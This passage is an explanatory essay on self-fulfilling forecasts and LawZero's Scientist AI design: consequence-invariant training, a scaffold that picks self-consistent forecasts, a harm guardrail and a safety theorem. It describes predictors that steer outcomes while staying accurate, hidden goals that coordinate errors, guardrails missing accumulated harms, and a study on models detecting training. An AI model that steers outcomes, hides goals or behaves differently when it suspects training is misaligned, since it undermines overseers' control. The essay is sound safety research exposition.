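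Their main convergence theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning the agent's initial beliefs give positive probability to the true universe. The agent's predictions of its own actions and observations then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Nothing has to stay constant, so the universe can contain other agents that are also learning.

This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent. If one agent adds a missing hypothesis about a second agent, the first agent's best policy may change. The second agent then needs a new hypothesis about the first, which may change the second agent's policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there are sets of hypotheses that contain the agents using them. One of their constructions extends *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device.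 They avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. The oracles are idealized, and the proof doesn't provide a practical training method.

The theory also yields two new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself and its similarity to other agents. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are optimal and stable given the agents' true similarities. Agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, and under further conditions they approach an embedded equilibrium. Both kinds can support cooperation between copies in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

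The gap between the two kinds matters because an agent sees the results only of the actions it takes. A newspaper that always publishes a forecast of 0.1 for the first bank will learn that runs follow 10% of the time. If it also wrongly believes that a forecast of 1 would cause a run only half the time, it will never try that forecast and so never discover the mistake.

The theory also helps to distinguish self-knowledge from steering. The agent learns its models of itself and its environment by Bayesian updating, which favors hypotheses only for their accuracy. It steers because a planner then uses those models to choose the action with the highest expected reward. If the action were a forecast and the reward were the forecast's score, the agent would reason like the evidential forecaster and, with accurate beliefs, publish 1 at the first bank.

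Now suppose there is no planner and the system reports the probability it gives to a run. If it is certain that it will publish p, it will report f(p), so its self-model is right only if f(p) = p. Like the forecaster who settles only on ratifiable reports, an honest predictor with accurate models of itself and its readers can therefore publish only self-consistent forecasts, and it needn't prefer any of them to the others. Under the officials' rule with the sharp threshold, no self-consistent forecast exists, so an honest predictor can't have an accurate self-model and the conditions of the convergence theorem can't all hold.

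### Whether language models can predict themselves

These arguments don't establish how much information real models have about their own output. A model that predicts itself correctly may have learned about its behavior from records that anyone else could study, so a correct prediction doesn't show special self-knowledge. A more informative test compares the model's predictions with those of a second model that has learned from records of the first model's behavior. If the first model still predicts itself better, it probably has information that the records don't contain.

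*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses two models in this way to study introspection, and concludes that language models can learn about themselves by introspecting. It focuses on access to facts about oneself, which is a small part of what people mean by introspection. This finding counts against assuming that a language model will be a dualist in John_Maxwell's sense, since his dualist would know itself only as an outside observer does.

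For a public forecast, a model would also have to predict how readers will respond to its answer and take that response into account when answering. A model might be good at predicting itself and never do this when asked about a bank. A model might also do this with very little introspection, as Bunthut's predictor does.

Changing the response function could help distinguish an honest self-modeling predictor from one that steers. In a simulation of the first bank, researchers could tell a model how depositors respond and that the newspaper's last forecast was 0.3. They could then move the upper self-consistent forecast from 0.9 to 0.95, which makes it the more predictable of the two stable forecasts. A predictor that works forward from its last forecast would still publish 0.1. One that picks the best-scoring honest forecast would switch to 0.95, and one that puts its score above honesty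 would publish 1.

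## The Scientist AI case for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build Scientist AI, a predictor that can forecast the effects of its own answers without preferring some effects to others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the design in February 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument for this design.

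LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. He can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then throwing the game. A *disinterested* predictor would have no such stake in the result. Bengio and colleagues first wrote that their predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, which describes the finished model. They later changed this to "is given no stake", which describes its training. Much of the paper's safety argument is meant to show that a predictor given no stake in training ends up having none.

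### Learning from who said what

The predictor receives a true-or-false statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, *contextualization* sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time.

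If a blogger writes that a bank is insolvent, the dataset records that he wrote it. Whether the bank is insolvent is a *latent variable*, an unobserved fact that the predictor must infer. Suppose that 10% of such banks are insolvent, and that the blogger would write this about 80% of insolvent banks and 20% of sound ones. Given the post, the probability that the bank is insolvent is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. An ordinary language model learns to continue the text as the blogger would. Scientist AI is meant to learn to estimate the probability that the bank is insolvent, so that it can explain what people say without imitating their goals.

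The target for every question is the *Bayesian posterior*, obtained by updating a broad prior over causal models of the world on the whole dataset. The prior favors models with short descriptions. The training loss must be zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on any strategy about what to report, although it can still be wrong. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so the predictor approximates it, helped by a second component that proposes relevant latent variables. The paper states what contextualization and the loss must achieve but doesn't supply finished algorithms.

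The predictor would start from random weights, unlike forecasters built from existing language models, so it would have no goals left over from earlier training.

### How consequence invariance differs from a stop-gradient

*Consequence invariance* forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The rule covers the loss, the updates and the choice of checkpoints.

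A stop-gradient on live outcomes is much narrower. It gives the newspaper's system no credit for changing an outcome, but still fits the system to the outcomes it changed. Consequence-invariant training uses a dataset that stays fixed for the whole run:

| | Stop-gradient on live outcomes | Consequence-invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for changing an outcome | None within an update | None |
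| Outcomes the model influenced | Enter training continually | Stay out of the current run |
| Choosing versions by live accuracy | Allowed | Forbidden |
| What settles on a self-consistent forecast | Repeated updates | Separate code at deployment |

The rule against choosing versions by live accuracy closes the route by which selection can restore the influence term.

Over several training runs, the two methods become more alike. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed effects of one predictor's answers into the next predictor's dataset. Critics of the 2025 design worried that a predictor could communicate with its successors by changing the world they would learn from. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run never uses those future data, so it can't reward the predictor for manipulating them. That removes the incentive to manipulate the data, but the influenced data still shape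 the successor.

Training for consequence invariance can also use a stop-gradient. In one construction, a first loss trains the predictor's beliefs about the past and about causal mechanisms. A second loss trains its predictions about the future, which take those beliefs as inputs through a stop-gradient. In the bank example, this would prevent the second loss from changing the predictor's explanation of past runs to improve its predictions about future ones. The stop-gradient in the newspaper example instead holds outcomes fixed. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet analyzed whether this construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

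### Who chooses the published forecast

When a forecast can change the outcome, the predictor learns during training to answer questions such as "If the newspaper published a 0.3 chance of a bank run, how likely would a run be?" It doesn't look for a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that would still be correct once published. The published number is an intervention, so it can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. Each question has a single posterior answer, even if several forecasts would be self-consistent.

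Ordinary program code, called the *scaffold*, then decides what to publish. It looks for a number q that the predictor still gives when told that q will be published:

q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's probability. If the predictor has learned the bank's response function correctly, the solutions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. In effect, the predictor supplies f and the scaffold solves f(p) = p.

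Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among the solutions by explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would select 0.1. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) mentions another option, choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the least committal prediction about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper would publish 0.6. Depositors would be much better off with a scaffold that considers consequences when it chooses.

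A *guardrail* also checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a named harm if the scaffold publishes the answer and if it publishes nothing, then compares the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run without a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.1 lowers the log-odds of a run, while 0.6 raises them by 1.25 and 0.9 by 3.04. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 on the increase in log-odds would release only the 0.1 forecast.

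If no self-consistent forecast exists, the scaffold can publish one that comes close to minimizing the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability. Under the officials' sharp-threshold rule, a forecast of 0.5 has the smallest gap, 0.5, and leads to a certain Covid-19 wave. A forecast of 0.501 has a gap of 0.501 and prevents the wave. The guardrail wouldn't block the 0.5 forecast, because officials also do nothing when no forecast is published, and the wave happens then too. Bengio and colleagues say their framework assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option.

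All of this depends on accurate answers about forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow causal mechanisms that also operated in the past, and they suggest adding toy situations to the data in which predictions affect outcomes. But depositors might react differently to a famous AI system than to a newspaper columnist. Suppose the old records suggest that depositors ignore forecasts. The predictor would then expect a 30% chance of a run whatever the newspaper published, and the scaffold would publish 0.3 as self-consistent, although the real probability would be 24.6%. According to the paper, an honest predictor should be uncertain when the data don't settle how people will respond, and the scaffold should then be more cautious. Whether a trained network would be uncertain in such cases is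 an empirical question.

### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

The absence of a reward for consequences is hard to define exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. They consider ways of relabeling possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives every event the same probability as it gives the relabeled event under the relabeled conditions. They prove that the posterior has this property.

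The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line in each round. If the published probability of a step right is between 0.25 and 0.75, it is also the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could steer the marker toward position 10 by publishing 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. Every forecast would still be exactly correct. A stop-gradient on live outcomes wouldn't prevent this steering, because the accuracy term is zero throughout the range.

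The symmetry condition does rule out the predictor that steers toward 10. If the prior treats left and right alike, relabeling can swap them, so a consequence-invariant predictor's probabilities for a step right at positions 5 and −5 must add up to 1. The steering predictor publishes 0.75 at both positions, which adds up to 1.5.

However, a predictor that steers toward position 0 passes, because it publishes 0.25 at 5 and 0.75 at −5. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. The bank is a harder case, because swapping "run" and "no run" doesn't preserve the depositors' lopsided response. Finer relabelings of the underlying chance events exist, but they constrain the predictor only if its query language can express the relabeled events. The paper calls this a critical caveat but doesn't analyze it.

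Bengio and colleagues require only that each training update treat relabeled predictors alike. They don't require the predictor itself to satisfy the condition throughout training, since a randomly initialized network almost certainly won't. If the initialization is symmetric too, training is just as likely to produce a predictor that steers toward −10 as one that steers toward 10. Training could still produce either one, so the safety case also needs a reason to think steering predictors are rare.

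### The safety theorem

The theorem covers harms that would require many wrong answers or a few very large errors. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. These probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

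Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band. Then at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion with the same R, the bound is 1, which offers no protection.

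The theorem requires C to be finite and training never to reach predictors that had zero probability at initialization. If there are finitely many bands, the second condition guarantees that some finite C exists. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if both numbers are small, which it doesn't prove. The safety case as a whole rests on these claims:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
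| The bound follows from R and C | Proved |
| Training is consequence-invariant | Design requirement, hard to verify from behavior |
| The posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, must hold for each deployment |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band (R is small) | Argued, not established for any specific harm |
| Training doesn't seek them out (C is small) | Argued, untested |

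Checking each answer with the guardrail doesn't establish that the posterior itself is safe. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 or more, and 30 answers each raise them by 0.09. If the increases add up, the probability of a harm that started at 1% rises to about 13%. A developer would need to know how the effects of separate answers combine, or limit the total risk from all of them.

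A simpler argument, which doesn't use R or C, also applies if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that arise during training, including the one a developer with a limited budget would deploy.

### Are coordinated errors really rare?

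Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate the case for a small R. Severely harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. They say that this calculation is only a heuristic and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

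The assumption that errors are independent is the weak point, because a single cause can produce thousands of them. If one predictor in 1,000 generally tended to underrate psychological harm, and this tendency produced all 10,000 errors, R would be at least 0.001. A goal would be one such cause, because a single steering rule that fits the historical data could coordinate any number of answers.

The appendix gives a more careful geometric argument, which in its simplest form assumes that a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with many dimensions. If 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter for the harm, an average of 1% of the squared error falls in those 10, and the probability that at least 10% does is below 10⁻³¹. But a network uses the same weights to answer many questions, so its errors may vary in far fewer ways. If 2 of 20 dimensions matter, the probability that at least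 10% of the squared error falls in them is 39%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

The Scientist AI reply to the worry about hidden goals is that the cause of the errors doesn't matter. A dangerous predictor must make the same coordinated errors whether they come from a goal inside the network or from ordinary approximation, so it already counts toward R. The training loss must also give weight to questions about harm, so that underestimating harm raises the loss. This reply counts dangerous predictors correctly, but the whole question then depends on the size of R, and a goal that the network easily learns to represent could also make C large.

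The case for a small C is that no training signal points toward dangerous predictors, so training could favor them only by accident. This is a more careful version of the argument from missing reward, because it allows for accidental correlations between danger and features that affect training. The paper suggests testing whether gradients, curvature or similar quantities predict which networks are dangerous among those with similar losses. If they do, training could concentrate on the dangerous ones without any reward for harm.

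R is even harder to measure, especially at low loss. Measuring it requires knowing what fraction of the random networks that predict well are dangerous, and almost no random network predicts well. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow loss band would count against the claim that R is small. Bengio and colleagues accept that finding none wouldn't prove the claim, and they suggest using methods from statistical physics to sample the rare networks that predict well.

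Another objection is that a network may encode information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor must give probabilities for the latent facts in its explanations, and that inconsistent explanations raise the loss. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network encodes may not be expressible in words.

### An honest predictor inside an agent

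A predictor with no stake in outcomes can still be part of a system that pursues goals. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio explained that an agent can be built from a program that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses actions based on those estimates.

The newspaper could do this with forecasts. If a program queried an honest predictor for the forecast with the lowest expected loss, the correct answer would be 1. If the program then published 1, it would cause a panic, even though the predictor had no preference about bank runs. A guardrail could block the forecast, but only if its designers had listed a bank run as a harm.

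LawZero holds that goals should be in code that people can inspect, rather than hidden in a network's weights. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the formal case doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on the predictor, deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. It leaves agents to future work, along with the question of whether the guarantees hold when several of these predictors interact. Bengio told Wiblin that newer work uses the same kind of mathematics to give agents similar guarantees.

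In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and worry that it may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so quickly. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, and that a predictor could be useful fairly early as a guardrail for agents that other companies build.

### Experiments so far

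The safety paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experimental study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers masked part of the models' internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes use this kind of masking during training, the study discusses whether a model could use these disturbances to recognize that it is in training. That possibility matters for any safety case that relies on testing, but the study doesn't show whether Scientist AI's training produces a disinterested predictor.

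In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components at scale. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether a predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective, to compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. Fine-tuning would be cheaper than training from scratch, but it wouldn't test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare at random initialization, because the model's weights would already reflect its earlier training.
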